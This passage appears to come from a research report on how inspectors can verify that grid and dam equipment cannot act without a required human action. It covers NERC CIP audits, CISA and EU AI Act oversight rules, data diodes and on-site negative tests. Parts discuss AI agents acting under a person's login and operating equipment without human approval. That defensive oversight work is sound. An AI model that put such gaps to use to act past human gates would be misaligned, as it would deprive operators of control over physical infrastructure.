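Suppose that 4 of the utility's 400 devices can close a breaker without the operator action that the owner says is necessary. If the auditors choose 30 devices at random, the probability that they choose none of the four is

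(370 × 369 × 368 × 367) / (400 × 399 × 398 × 397) ≈ 0.73.

If the auditors sampled 30 devices, they would have about a 27% chance of including at least one of the four with the problem. To raise this to 95%, they would need to sample 211 devices, more than half of the total. If only one device had the problem, a sample of 30 would include it 7.5% of the time.

Those figures are the chance that the auditors choose the device, not that they notice the problem. If the Level 2 evidence consists of patches, ports and login records, the auditors could choose all four devices and still learn nothing about the missing human action.

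Auditors can target their samples. NERC's sample sets use criteria such as device type and location, and an experienced auditor could concentrate on PLCs in substations. If all four problem devices were among 40 such PLCs, a random sample of 30 from that group would almost certainly include at least one.

Sampling makes sense for CIP's purposes. If 30 of 30 sampled devices have current patches, the owner's patching process probably works, and one missed patch may be minor. But a single device that can operate the breaker without human action disproves the claim that a human action is required. An inspector checking that claim should therefore start from the breaker and examine every device that can send it a command, which might be only five or ten of the 400.

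### Remote access by a person

The CIP rule that comes closest to requiring a person covers remote access. Under CIP-005, anyone who connects to a protected network from outside must go through an intermediate system, a computer that admits only authorised users, and must prove their identity in at least two ways, such as a password and a token.

This applies only to what NERC calls Interactive Remote Access. The definition now in force covers access that a person starts with remote access technology from a computer outside all of the owner's protected networks. It excludes "system-to-system process communications".

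A command to close the 500-kilovolt breaker might begin in any of these ways:

- An engineer connects from home and sends the command. This is Interactive Remote Access, so she has to authenticate herself.
- An operator in the control centre clicks on the breaker. Her workstation is already inside one of the owner's protected networks, so this isn't Interactive Remote Access.
- Restoration software on a control-centre server sends the command automatically. This is system-to-system communication, so the remote-access rule doesn't apply either.

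The rule therefore does not distinguish the operator's click from the automatic command. It requires the engineer to authenticate because she connects from outside, as an attacker probably would.

An AI agent that controls a remote desktop would be harder to classify, because it isn't a person but might use the same program and login as one. An owner could argue that the agent's session falls outside the definition, and an auditor could reply that the session belongs to the person who started the agent. The auditor's reading seems safer. Even under that reading, the person might authenticate once in the morning and the agent might send commands all day, a weakness that login tokens also have.

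### Do other requirements catch automatic commands?

Other parts of the standards do control communication between machines. Under CIP-005, the substation firewall needs a rule to let the control-centre server send messages to the PLC, and the rule needs a recorded reason, such as "breaker control". But the firewall would admit the same message whether an operator's click or a timer triggered it.

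The requirements on suppliers explicitly cover system-to-system access. An owner must be able to tell when a supplier has an active remote session, automatic or not, and be able to disconnect it. This lets the owner's staff override the supplier, but the requirements don't require anyone to approve what the supplier's computer does during the session.

CIP-007's identity rules apply to interactive users, and the standard requires logs of logins but not of breaker commands. Monitoring under CIP-015 could reveal a strange command inside the network, but an automatic command that the server sends every night would look normal, and the monitoring software might treat it as part of the baseline.

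The standards rely on firewalls, port restrictions and monitoring to control automatic commands. These measures can show that a command came from a permitted computer, but an inspector would still have to find out what made the computer send it.

### Which version applies

FERC's *Virtualization Reliability Standards* (Order No. 919, March 2026) approved new versions of 11 CIP standards, mainly to accommodate virtual machines, which let one physical computer run several separate systems. It also approved 18 revised definitions, including the one for Interactive Remote Access.

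In NERC's final draft, the new definition still covers access by a person and excludes system-to-system communication. It adds access to the management interfaces of virtual machines. It also covers a connection that the owner converts to a simpler protocol on the way to an older device, as happens in many substations. More remote sessions by people will therefore need authentication, but automatic commands will remain outside the rule.

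The old versions are still in force for most owners. Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Approves Virtualization CIP Reliability Standards and Definitions* (2026) gives 26 May 2026 as the order's effective date and 1 April 2028 as the date for the new standards. But the order sets that second date as the first day of the first calendar quarter that is 24 months after the order took effect, which is 1 July 2028. The *CMEP September 2026 Update Letter* (2026) from ReliabilityFirst, one of the regional bodies, gives only the year 2028 for mandatory compliance.

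Owners may also adopt the new versions early, at 6, 12 or 18 months after the order took effect. The first date was in late November 2026, so an inspector now has to ask each owner which version it follows.

The new CIP-010 will let owners manage changes without relying only on a baseline. FERC explains that this is because virtual systems change often. It might lead some owners to keep better records of settings, but the stated purpose is to accommodate virtual machines, and nothing in it refers to human approval.

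Another change affects devices that can't meet a requirement. Currently, the owner applies for an exception and explains how it will reduce the risk. Under the new wording, the owner can decide that a device isn't capable and choose an equally effective alternative. FERC worried that this would remove oversight, so it ordered NERC to set clear criteria and require reports. Those reports could help an inspector of human gates, because they may identify older devices that can't check who is sending a command.

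### What FERC's auditors have found

The first of the three lessons in FERC's 2025 report concerns control centres that owners had rated too low. A centre that operates at least 1,500 megawatts of generation within one interconnected grid must have a medium rating. Some owners had left small generators on local lines out of that total. The auditors found owners that operated more than 500 such generators, with a combined capacity of over 1,700 megavolt-amperes. The other two lessons are that owners should check the work of third parties that handle their compliance and consider the risks of cloud services.

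FERC's staff released the next report on 13 October 2026. Ampyx Cyber's *FERC 2026 CIP Audit Findings* describes three new lessons. Some owners of solar, wind or battery plants had started commercial operation without registering with NERC or rating their systems, and one ran above the threshold for more than a year before it registered. Several other companies had each rated their generation systems as low impact, although an affiliate or contractor controlled all of them from one place and their combined generation was large enough for a medium rating.

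For an inspector, the shared control centre is the most useful of these findings. She might find no automatic start command in a wind farm's local equipment and conclude that somebody has to start the turbines by hand. But the command could come from a contractor in another state, whose computers aren't in the wind farm's inventory. NERC appears to take this problem seriously, since its audit priorities for 2027 place shared control under security, according to Ampyx Cyber's *NERC 2027 CMEP Implementation Plan*.

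The remaining 2026 lesson is about AI tools. FERC's staff found that companies were increasingly using tools such as ChatGPT, Google Gemini and Microsoft 365 Copilot in networks covered by the CIP standards. Companies generally controlled the tools but differed in how they handled the tools' access to systems and information. FERC connected this to CIP-004, which covers who may have access. An auditor following that lesson would ask what the tool can reach and who authorised it, but not necessarily whether it had taken over a decision that an operator used to make.

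Ampyx Cyber's *AI Change Control and NERC CIP* goes further than the standards. It recommends that utilities review an AI tool again if its human approval points change, because these determine whether the tool can act or only give advice. The utility would keep records of the workflow settings, the approver's role, any exceptions and each sign-off. An inspector of human gates would want these records. But this is a consultancy's advice, and the post notes that FERC's report creates no new standard. It also warns that a supplier can update an AI model without changing anything in the CIP-010 baseline.

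### Certified operators and "the final input"

NERC's operating standards deal with people more directly. PER-003 requires organisations that oversee reliability across a region, operate transmission lines or balance supply with demand to staff their real-time operating positions with people who hold a valid NERC certificate. An auditor can check this by comparing the shift schedule with the certificates.

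PER-003 is therefore a staffing rule, and a company could comply with it while software restored every line. It doesn't cover the staff who run individual power stations.

The definition of a control centre similarly assumes that people work there. The version that FERC quotes in its 2025 report describes facilities "hosting operating personnel" who monitor and control the grid in real time. Under a literal reading, a building full of servers that ran the grid with nobody present might not be a control centre, though the servers could still fall under CIP through the equipment they control. FERC approved a revised definition in March 2026, but it can't take effect before the new CIP-002 (Federal Register, 2026), so the older wording will apply until 2028 unless an owner adopts the changes early.

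In a November 2024 white paper on AI in real-time grid operations, NERC said that operators should have "the final input". This seems to support human gates, but an owner might argue that an override, such as ten seconds to cancel an automatic sequence, also gives the operator the final input.

An auditor couldn't cite an owner for ignoring the paper, because it isn't a standard. Under section 215, a standard becomes mandatory when FERC approves it. The paper could still influence what owners buy and what NERC proposes later. In the proceeding on CIP-003-11, a standard for low-impact systems, NERC told FERC that its CIP Roadmap would compare the existing standards with new risks, including AI. NERC expected this work to help it decide whether further studies, guidance or new standards were necessary, according to the Federal Register.

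A binding rule would need more precise wording. It could name the operations that must require a human action, such as re-energising a line after a fault, and require owners to show that automation can't perform them alone. Even a rule that covered only the largest substations would give auditors a reason to look at the key switch.

### Reusing the CIP evidence

An inspector of human gates could save a lot of time by starting with the owner's CIP records. She would need the owner's permission, because many of them are confidential. The following would probably help most:

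| CIP record | How it could help | What she would have to add |
|---|---|---|
| Device inventory (CIP-002) | Finds the controllers and their outside connections | Hardwired parts, unlisted devices and computers owned by others |
| Firewall rules and reasons (CIP-005) | Shows which computers may send commands to the PLC | What makes each computer send them |
| Entry logs (CIP-006) | Shows who entered the substation, and when | The time of each breaker operation |
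| Ports and login records (CIP-007) | Shows other ways into the device | Records of commands, including automatic ones |
| Baselines and change records (CIP-010) | Identifies the software versions under review | Mode settings, PLC logic and approval steps |
| Traffic monitoring (CIP-015) | May reveal an unexpected source of commands | The operator action, if any, behind each command |

The entry logs allow a simple check. Suppose the owner says that the breaker can't close until somebody in the substation turns a key. If the breaker closed at 3:12 a.m. and nobody had entered the substation for two days, the inspector has probably found a route that needs no human. The check is weaker if someone entered the previous afternoon, because CIP-006 requires a record of when employees enter but not of when they leave. Finding that someone was in the building when the breaker closed wouldn't prove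 much either, since the PLC could still have closed it.

She would also have to trace the wiring back from the breaker, as in the spillway example, because the CIP records don't cover it. Then she could add four columns to the owner's inventory: the operation each device can cause, the human action required each time, the part that enforces this requirement, and the people who can change or bypass that part. For the first of the two neighbouring PLCs, she would enter "close the breaker", "turn the key", "switch in the coil's wire" and "anyone able to rewire the panel". For the second PLC, she would enter "none" under human action.

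## Do rules on AI in industrial plants make human approval checkable?

Rules written for AI address whether a human must act more directly than the CIP standards do, but most require only that a person be able to intervene. The most useful guidance for an inspector is about network connections. If an AI system can read a plant's data but can't send anything back, a person has to relay its advice to the plant, and an inspector can examine the point where the connection stops.

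### The 2025 guidance

CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) is the main guidance for plant owners. CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, wrote it with its Australian counterpart, the ACSC, and seven other agencies from the United States, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the UK. The guidance is voluntary, and three of its recommendations concern human control.

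The agencies advise owners to limit AI's active control of OT "without a human in the loop". An inspector couldn't verify that this control is limited, because the agencies set no threshold. She could verify a more specific claim, such as that the AI can't open a spillway gate until an operator turns a key, by tracing the routes back from the gate's motor. The agencies also allow for AI that updates control logic, and suggest adding points where a person can intervene. Such a point could block the AI's action until a person approves it, or only let a person override the AI.

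They also advise owners to send data out of the OT network without giving the AI system lasting access back into it. An inspector can check this by examining the cables and firewall rules.

The remaining recommendation is to log the AI's decisions under an identity distinct from those of users and other machines. To check this, an inspector could have the AI and an operator each make the same harmless change, then see whether the log shows who made which change. If the AI uses an operator's login, its commands will look like the operator's. Even an accurate log shows only who sent a command, not whether anyone had to approve it. Some plants may not have good enough records for this test. Robert M. Lee (2026), in *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI*, warns that industry is adopting AI faster than it is extending its security monitoring. Lee runs Dragos, a company that sells such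 monitoring.

The agencies note that AI decisions can be hard to trace or explain, which complicates audits. This matters less when the audit is checking whether a human must approve an action, because an inspector who has confirmed that the AI can't reach a valve's actuator doesn't need to know why it recommended opening the valve.

Later US guidance doesn't appear to have made any of this binding:

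- On 1 May 2026, CISA (2026) and five partner agencies released guidance on adopting AI agents, which can act on their own.
- Four days later CISA announced CI Fortify, which asks owners to plan for a crisis in which telecommunications, internet and suppliers are unreliable. Crowell & Moring's *CISA's CI Fortify Initiative Signals New Expectations for Critical Infrastructure Resilience* (2026) describes it as non-binding.
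- In October, CISA and the NSA published voluntary guidance on the closed environments in which developers test AI models, as Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, reports. It is for AI developers, not plant owners.

### How one-way transfer works

Most network links carry traffic both ways, even when the useful data goes in one direction. When a plant's server sends a water-level reading to an outside computer, that computer usually sends back acknowledgements so that the server can resend anything that went missing. If the plant "pushes" data out, it opens the connection itself, but replies still come back along it. A faulty or compromised program at the plant could treat part of a reply as a command. A firewall can restrict the replies, but somebody can change its settings.

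A data diode removes the return path physically. In a common design, one optical fibre joins the two networks, with a light source at the plant's end and a light sensor at the other. The outside computer has nothing to transmit with, so no software change can reverse the flow. A transfer works like this:

1. The plant's server passes a reading to a sending computer, which acknowledges it in the usual way.
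2. The sending computer adds a serial number and an error check, and transmits the reading as pulses of light.
3. A receiving computer outside checks the reading and stores it.
4. The AI reads the stored copy.

The receiving computer can detect a missing reading from a gap in the serial numbers, but it can't request it again. The sender may therefore transmit everything twice. If one message in 10,000 goes missing and the losses are independent, both copies go missing once in 100 million.

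CISA and its partners recommend "one-way transfer patterns" for data going to business networks, and audited holding areas for that data as it leaves. An owner could try to follow that advice with a firewall alone, so the inspector has to ask which kind of one-way link the plant has. She can inspect a diode by seeing which end has the light source and checking that no second fibre runs back, but for a firewall she has to read the rules and reread them after every change.

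At the dam, a diode would stop the flood-forecasting program from sending the PLC a low target water level and so opening the spillway gate. The forecast would appear on a separate screen, and an operator would have to type in the new target.

However, the PLC could still open the spillway gate by itself once it had a target. The diode shows that this forecasting program can't operate the gate, but other automation still might. A diode also doesn't restrict AI on the plant's side of it. According to CISA, some modern PLCs already run small trained models, and some OT devices come with built-in AI that may need an internet connection. The agencies advise owners to keep an inventory of their AI components, and the inspector should ask to see it.

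### A modem or a pasted file

A second connection can bypass the diode, such as a modem that a contractor left on the PLC or an engineer's laptop that joins both networks. *Cyber experts call on CISA to create mandatory federal OT rules* (Greig, 2026) describes recent attacks on hundreds of water systems in at least 12 US states. Many of the affected devices should never have been online, had default passwords or none, and shared a network with non-operational equipment. The industry group that Greig quotes wants CISA to set binding rules, but only for OT that federal agencies own.

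Even a careful owner has to get software updates into the plant somehow. An inspector could ask how the last one arrived, since the answer may reveal a connection that isn't on the diagram.

The person who carries the advice can also become a weak point. Suppose the AI produces a file of hourly water-level targets for the coming year, and an operator pastes in all 8,760 unread. The plant did require a human action, but that one action could lead to hundreds of openings, which breaks the earlier rule that each press allows at most one. Loading a PLC program that the AI wrote creates the same problem. The operator might also get tired of retyping and write a script that copies each recommendation across, which would amount to a second connection.

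A designer could reduce the risk by having the PLC accept one target at a time and discard it after an hour. Examining the cables won't show whether the operator thinks about the number before typing it. That depends on automation bias, people's tendency to over-rely on a machine's output.

### What Article 14 requires

The EU's AI Act is binding law. Its rule on human oversight, which the European Commission's *Article 14* gives as amended to July 2026, applies to AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk. The provider, meaning the company that develops the system or markets it as its own, must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, those people must be able to:

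- understand the system's limits and watch for faults
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output
- stop the system with a button or something similar, so that it halts in a safe state.

These are requirements for a human override. An AI system that closed a breaker on its own could comply with them if an operator could stop it. An override may also come too late, because some actions, such as releasing water from a dam, can't be reversed.

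Recital 73, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, goes a little further by calling for built-in constraints, where appropriate, that the system can't override by itself (as reproduced on the website of the law firm Mishcon de Reya). A maximum opening for the spillway gate would be such a constraint, but the AI could still choose any smaller opening without human approval.

The Act requires approval before action only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a list, and has no similar rule for power stations or dams. The organisation using the system may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. The rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law treats the requirement as disproportionate. An inspector could check whether the software waits for two confirmations,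 although one person with two logins could supply both.

### Which plant systems count as high-risk

AI in critical infrastructure is high-risk if its provider intends it as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the definition of a safety component. A component now qualifies if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property, or if its failure would endanger them. AI used solely for non-safety aspects of things like efficiency, convenience or automation doesn't qualify, unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

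Restoration software could fall on either side of that distinction. Its purpose is to shorten power cuts, which sounds like service efficiency, but a mistaken command could energise a power line while a crew was working on it. Software that follows fixed rules may not count as AI, in which case the Act doesn't apply, even if the software closes breakers.

The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) would narrow the class further, to systems used by organisations that a member state has formally identified as critical. Assessors would also have to consider whether a backup system could prevent the harm. The draft predates the new definition. It isn't binding, but national authorities are expected to follow the Commission's approach, according to Addleshaw Goddard's *EU AI Act draft Commission guidelines classification high risk AI systems*.

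The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* gives examples for electricity grids that show how hard it is to decide which tools are high-risk. A tool that finds anomalies in grid data is high-risk if it supports decisions about critical functions such as shutdown. A tool that finds anomalies for an operator to check is not, because it only "enriches" the operator's decision. A tool that warns the control centre of a coming outage and leaves the operator to switch the loads is not high-risk either. Article 14 would then not apply to some of the tools whose advice a person has to carry out.

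### Who assesses the system, and when

For critical infrastructure, the provider assesses its own system. The European Commission's *Article 43* prescribes a procedure called internal control, which doesn't involve a notified body (the EU's term for an independent assessor). Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control* reproduces the steps, in which the provider checks its quality management system, examines its technical documentation against the Act's requirements, and verifies its design and development process.

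None of these steps requires a visit to the plant. A provider could correctly conclude that its software has a working stop button without knowing whether the breaker's wiring includes a key switch. The provider must repeat the assessment after a substantial modification. If a system keeps learning in use, changes that the provider planned and documented at the first assessment don't count as substantial modifications.

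The Commission can require outside assessment later. Until then, outside scrutiny would come mainly from national authorities that supervise products on the market. The Omnibus gave the EU's AI Office sole responsibility for some AI systems but left out those in critical infrastructure.

The requirements aren't yet in force. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the Omnibus postponed this to 2 December 2027 for critical infrastructure and the other uses that the Act lists as high-risk. For AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws, the date is now 2 August 2028.

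Systems already in service before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly. A supplier that has sold one unit by then can keep selling the same design without meeting the new requirements. A utility could therefore install such a system in 2029, and Article 14 would not apply to it. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

### Override or gate?

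None of these texts demands that an operation be technically impossible without a person:

| Provision | What it demands | Force | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| CISA on active control | Limits on AI control without a person in the loop | Voluntary | A specific claim about a named operation |
| CISA on data transfer | No lasting access into the OT network | Voluntary | Cables, diodes and firewall rules |
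| Article 14, general rule | Ability to intervene | Binding for high-risk AI, once it applies | Whether the stop works and leaves the plant safe |
| Article 14, biometric rule | Approval by two people before action | Binding once it applies, with exceptions | Whether the software waits for both |
| Recital 73 | Limits the AI can't override, where appropriate | Explanatory | Which device enforces the limits |

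There are good reasons for flexibility. Article 14 lets oversight vary with the risk, the context and the system's autonomy. The Commission's examples of safety components include an AI system that controls fire alarms in a data centre and one that triggers a safe stop, and both would be more dangerous if they had to wait for a person. The law also covers AI used in hiring and credit scoring, which have no circuit for a key switch. A gate that relies on remote approval could leave a plant stuck during the kind of communications failure that CI Fortify asks owners to plan for, although a switch at the plant would still work.

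The argument for a hard gate is that an override works only if somebody notices the problem in time. CISA and its partners warn that problems with AI in active control can escalate before operators notice them. If an AI system attempts 50 mistaken breaker closings a year, and an operator with ten seconds to cancel each one catches 90%, five still go ahead. With a gate, none goes ahead without her approval, though she might approve some of them.

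Stopping the AI also helps only if the plant can manage without it. An article on the website The IT Nerd (2026) cites a survey in which only 15% of respondents said their organisations could fully sustain manual operation for more than 48 hours. CISA recommends being able to fall back on either manual operation or traditional automation. In many plants the fallback would probably be an older program, which may also have ways to act without a human.

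A gate is also easier to verify. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025), a position paper, describes possible tests for Article 14, from simple checklists to expensive experiments on whether oversight works. A checklist can confirm that there is a stop button. To show with 95% confidence that operators miss fewer than 1 in 100 dangerous commands, an experimenter would need 299 trials in a row without a miss (0.99²⁹⁹ ≈ 0.05). If a gate is in the actuator's only supply, an inspector can check it by tracing one circuit and withholding the human action.

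A regulator could reasonably require an override for fast protective functions and a gate for slow operations. EU law already requires approval before action in the biometric rule, and a similar clause, backed by a hardware requirement, could cover re-energising a line.

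## What can tests on site show that drawings cannot?

An inspector has to visit the plant because the installed equipment may differ from its drawings. A contractor may have added a wire, an engineer may have left a key in the wrong position, or the manufacturer may have fitted a radio that the manual doesn't mention. On site, she can also try to operate the equipment without the person whose action is supposed to be required. She should leave those trials until last, because she won't know which commands to try until she has seen what connects to the actuator.

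### Following the cables

Suppose she is checking the substation breaker and its key switch. She works back from the closing coil, as in the paper analysis, but now she follows the real wires and marks each one on the drawing. If she finds three wires at a terminal where the drawing shows two, she has to trace the third to its end.

With the circuit dead, the auditor can put a resistance meter across the key switch. When nobody is turning the key, the meter should show an open circuit. A low reading means that another path joins the two sides of the switch, perhaps a jumper that an electrician forgot to remove. But the meter won't detect a relay that is open during the test and closes later, so she still has to look behind the panel.

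New equipment needs this check too. Machine Design's *Defeat the Interlock, Lose a Hand* describes a worker who lost a hand and part of his arm in a paper baler at a recycling facility. A sensor should have stopped the baler from compressing paper while its gate was open, but somebody had bypassed it. The workers probably lacked the technical knowledge to do this, so the investigators concluded that the baler had arrived with the bypass in place and that someone should have found it on delivery.

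### Switches, keys and the installed program

Next, the inspector records the position of every selector, key and bypass switch on the route, with a photograph and the time. A drawing shows what each position does, but not which one the plant uses.

In 2017, attackers used malware called Triton against the safety controllers at a petrochemical plant in the Middle East, the computers that shut the process down in an emergency. The FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022) attributes it to a Russian government research institute. Each controller had a key switch, and the malware needed the key in the "PROGRAM" position to work, according to a US advisory reproduced in AusCERT's *ESB 2018.1187* (2018). Trend Micro's *TRITON Wielding Its Trident* reports that the key was in that position during the attack. The FBI's notice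 doesn't confirm this, but *Cyber Risk to Mission Case Study* (Jeffries, Saravia and colleagues, 2022), from the US research organisation MITRE, says that poor security practices had left the controller open to programming. The plant shut down safely, partly because the malware had bugs.

So the plant already had a physical control that should have stopped this malware, and any drawing of the controller would have shown it.

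Looking at the key shows only where it was on the day of the visit. The FBI recommends regular audits of the physical keys. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security (2017) passed on the manufacturer's advice to remove the key, keep it somewhere secure, and have the operators' screens show an alarm whenever the switch is in the programming position. If the plant logs that alarm, the inspector can see how often the switch was moved to that position over the past year and ask about each occasion.

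The auditor also has to confirm that the PLC is running the program the reviewers examined. Usually she would read the installed program out of the PLC and compare its hash, a short number computed from the file, with the hash of the reviewed copy. Changing a single character in the file almost certainly changes the hash. A mismatch may be harmless, for example if an engineer recompiled the same program with newer tools, but until somebody explains it, she can't rely on the earlier review.

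A matching hash isn't enough by itself, because switching to Auto Mode, forcing an output or replacing the firmware underneath the program might leave the hash unchanged. The inspector should record the mode, any forced outputs and the firmware version. The comparison also relies on the PLC to return an accurate copy of its own program, which a compromised PLC might not do.

### Forgotten lines and undeclared radios

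Network diagrams can omit whole connections. On 25 January 2003, a computer worm got into the network of the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio. The company's firewall would have blocked the worm, but a consultant's data line joined the company's network behind the firewall, according to the NRC's *Potential Vulnerability of Plant Computer Network to Worm Infection* (2003). Operators lost a display of important safety measurements for 4 hours 50 minutes and the plant's process computer for over six hours, although the control and protection functions kept working.

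An auditor could have read every rule in that firewall and found nothing wrong. The NRC had warned owners about such connections in February 2002. The company's IT staff had dealt with the warning but didn't tell the plant's computer engineers what they had done. Afterwards the plant put a second firewall between its own network and the company's, and required staff to document every external connection.

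The inspector can look for lines like this by following each cable that leaves the network cabinets. She can also ask for the site's telephone and mobile-data bills, since a modem's connection probably appears on one of them even if nobody remembers installing the modem.

Radios are harder to find because they have no cable to follow. A spectrum analyser, which displays radio signals by frequency, can detect a radio only while the radio is transmitting. If a hidden radio sends a two-second message once a day at an unpredictable time, an hour of listening has about a 4% chance of catching it. Opening the case and comparing the circuit boards with the parts list can reveal a silent radio, but this takes an expert and may void the warranty.

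Undeclared radios became a public issue in May 2025 because of solar inverters, which convert direct current from solar panels into alternating current for the grid. Reuters, in an article republished by TechCentral, cited two unnamed people who said US experts had found communication devices not listed in the product documents inside some Chinese inverters. One of the two people said experts had also found such devices, including cellular radios, in batteries from several Chinese suppliers. Utilities typically use firewalls to block direct communication with China, and a separate radio could bypass them. But Reuters couldn't determine how many inverters or batteries the experts had examined. The security writer Bruce Schneier (2025), in *Communications Backdoor in Chinese Power Inverters*, called the article "short on fact and long on innuendo" and asked for named sources.

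The US Department of Energy's laboratories later inspected about 30 inverters and found two whose communications differed from the official documents. They judged both differences unintentional, according to pv magazine's *U.S. authorities find no definitive evidence of hidden devices* (2026). This is much better evidence of incomplete documents than of sabotage, but it doesn't rule out sabotage. Even if the 30 were a random sample and the laboratories would have recognised any malicious device, up to about 1 inverter in 10 could still be malicious at 95% confidence (0.905³⁰ ≈ 0.05).

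The department attributes such gaps to "as built" documents, which often list only the communication features that somebody has activated. A radio could therefore be present but switched off and missing from the paperwork. The department advises owners to check what their devices can do and to disable whatever they don't need.

US restrictions have since gone further than these findings. *US government bans foreign-produced inverters* (Touriño Jacobo, 2026) reports that the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) listed foreign-made inverters as a national security threat in July 2026. The FCC narrowed the restrictions a month later, which *FCC Narrows Covered List Restrictions on Foreign Power Inverters* (Casper, 2026) calls a reversal of course. The FCC exempted inverters eligible for a US manufacturing tax credit, but its new definition also covers wired inverters (Touriño Jacobo, 2026,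 *FCC removes eligible 45X inverters from foreign ban, includes wired ones*). An inspector would have to look inside an exempt inverter as carefully as a banned one, because its country of manufacture doesn't show what it can connect to.

### Watching the network

Once the inspector knows the connections, she can record the traffic on them. She attaches a recorder that receives a copy of the traffic and can't transmit, leaves it running for perhaps two weeks, and then compares the commands with the operators' actions. If the recorder captured 40 closing commands and the control centre logged 36 clicks, something other than those clicks may have triggered the other four.

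This works only for events that happen while she is recording. On 7 March 2008, Unit 2 of the Hatch nuclear plant in Georgia shut down automatically from full power after it lost the pumps that normally supply its reactor with water. The NRC's *Event Notification Report for March 10, 2008* (2008) lists the cause of that loss as under investigation. Three months later, Krebs (2008) reported in the Washington Post article *Cyber Incident Blamed for Nuclear Power Plant Shutdown* that an engineer had installed a software update on one computer in the plant's business network, and that the reactor was down for 48 hours.

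Technicians at the company knew that some business computers had two-way communication with the control network. But the engineer didn't know that the software synchronised data between the two networks, or that restarting the business computer would also reset a machine on the control side (Krebs attributes this account to a company spokeswoman). So the link was in somebody's records, but those records apparently didn't show what a restart would do. In 2008 the GAO, the auditing agency of the US Congress, found that the Tennessee Valley Authority, like Hatch, had a corporate network connected to its control networks.

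Two weeks of recording before the Hatch update might have shown only routine data. To find effects like the one at Hatch, the inspector could ask staff to restart each connected office computer during a planned outage while she watches the control side.

### Withholding the human action

By this stage the inspector has a list of everything that might close the breaker. She can now run negative tests to see whether it stays open when nobody turns the key. The cut sets from the earlier analysis tell her which commands to combine. A reasonable sequence would be:

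1. Turn the key, send a closing command and confirm that the breaker closes.
2. Open the breaker, leave the key alone, and send the command from the PLC, the control centre and the maintenance laptop in turn.
3. Repeat this in each operating mode, and again just after the PLC restarts.
4. Turn the key for one closing, open the breaker, and try to close it a second time without another turn.
5. Turn the key again and confirm that the breaker still closes.

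The first and last steps are easy to skip, but the result means little without them. If a fuse had blown, the breaker would have stayed open throughout, and the key switch would have appeared to work. The restart in step 3 checks for the kind of fault the Finnish reviewers found, where the logic could skip an operator's acknowledgement at start-up.

The inspector also has to wait long enough after each command. Oracle's restoration software begins switching about 25 seconds after a fault, so an inspector who stopped watching after ten seconds would wrongly record a pass before the breaker closed.

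The number of tests grows quickly. A breaker with five sources of commands, three modes and four starting conditions has 60 combinations to test. At five minutes each, they take five hours, which is manageable for one breaker but not for 400.

### Doing this without an accident

Each of these tests might succeed in operating the equipment, so the inspector has to arrange for that to be harmless.

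The best time to test is during a planned outage. Substation staff can open and padlock the disconnect switches on both sides of the breaker so that the breaker can close without energising anything. At many dams, a crew can lower temporary barriers upstream of the spillway gate so that the gate can rise without releasing water. Auditors can then test the real program, wiring and actuator together.

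If an outage isn't possible, an electrician can disconnect the breaker's closing coil and put a lamp in its place. The lamp lights if a closing current arrives. But if she removes only the wire on the drawing, a second, unrecorded wire that joins the circuit at the coil's terminal could still close the breaker while the lamp stays dark. The lamp also can't show whether a mechanical fault might release the breaker's spring.

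A simulator or test bench is the safest option. Engineers run a copy of the program on the same model of PLC and feed it artificial signals, including signals for dangerous conditions that nobody would create in a real plant. But they are testing only the copy and the bench wiring, so they won't find a jumper behind a panel in the substation.

### What a pass or a failure proves

If the breaker closes without anyone turning the key, the owner's claim is false. The inspector only has to make sure that nobody turned the key during the test and that her own equipment didn't create the path that closed the breaker.

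If the breaker stays open, the test shows that those commands failed under those conditions, but untested routes may still work. A negative result is therefore much stronger evidence when cable tracing has already shown that all current to the coil must pass through the key switch.

The auditor should also find out what kept the breaker open, because one safeguard can hide a fault in another. This happened with the Therac-20, a radiation therapy machine that had independent protective circuits and mechanical interlocks. For its successor, the Therac-25, the manufacturer AECL relied more on software and didn't duplicate all of this hardware. Between June 1985 and January 1987, Therac-25 machines gave six patients massive overdoses, and some of them died. Leveson and Turner (1993), in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, found that the Therac-20 had related software faults, which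 nobody had noticed because its hardware interlocks had prevented any injuries.

A tester who tried to make a Therac-20 overdose a patient would have failed, and might have credited the software rather than the hardware interlocks. That conclusion would have been dangerous with the next model, the Therac-25, which lacked those interlocks. AECL's 1983 safety analysis apparently left out software errors, and it put the probability that the computer would select the wrong mode at 4 in a billion without justifying the figure. After the accidents, AECL added a hardware circuit that stops the beam after one pulse if it detects an unsafe level of radiation, as Leveson and Turner describe.

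For the breaker, this means testing each barrier with the others bypassed. If both the PLC's program and the key switch are supposed to prevent an unapproved closing, the inspector has an engineer force the PLC's output on, so that only the key switch can prevent it. She should also repeat the tests whenever the owner replaces the panel with a newer model. Hardware backups can mislead her too, because where designers still use them, software often controls them, as Leveson observes in a later article, *The Therac-25*.

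### The LOGIIC tests

The closest published example of negative testing on industrial equipment comes from LOGIIC, a partnership between oil and gas companies and the US Department of Homeland Security. *Getting to the HART of the Matter* (Tinnel and Cochrane, 2021) describes LOGIIC's tests of safety instruments, such as the pressure sensors and gas detectors that signal a safety controller to shut a plant down. Anyone who changes a sensor's limits could stop the plant from shutting down when it should.

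Engineers adjust these instruments from a management computer. In some plants, the computer's messages go through the safety controller, which can block them. In others, they go through a multiplexer, which forwards messages without checking them. LOGIIC wanted to know whether sending the messages through the safety controller protected the instruments better.

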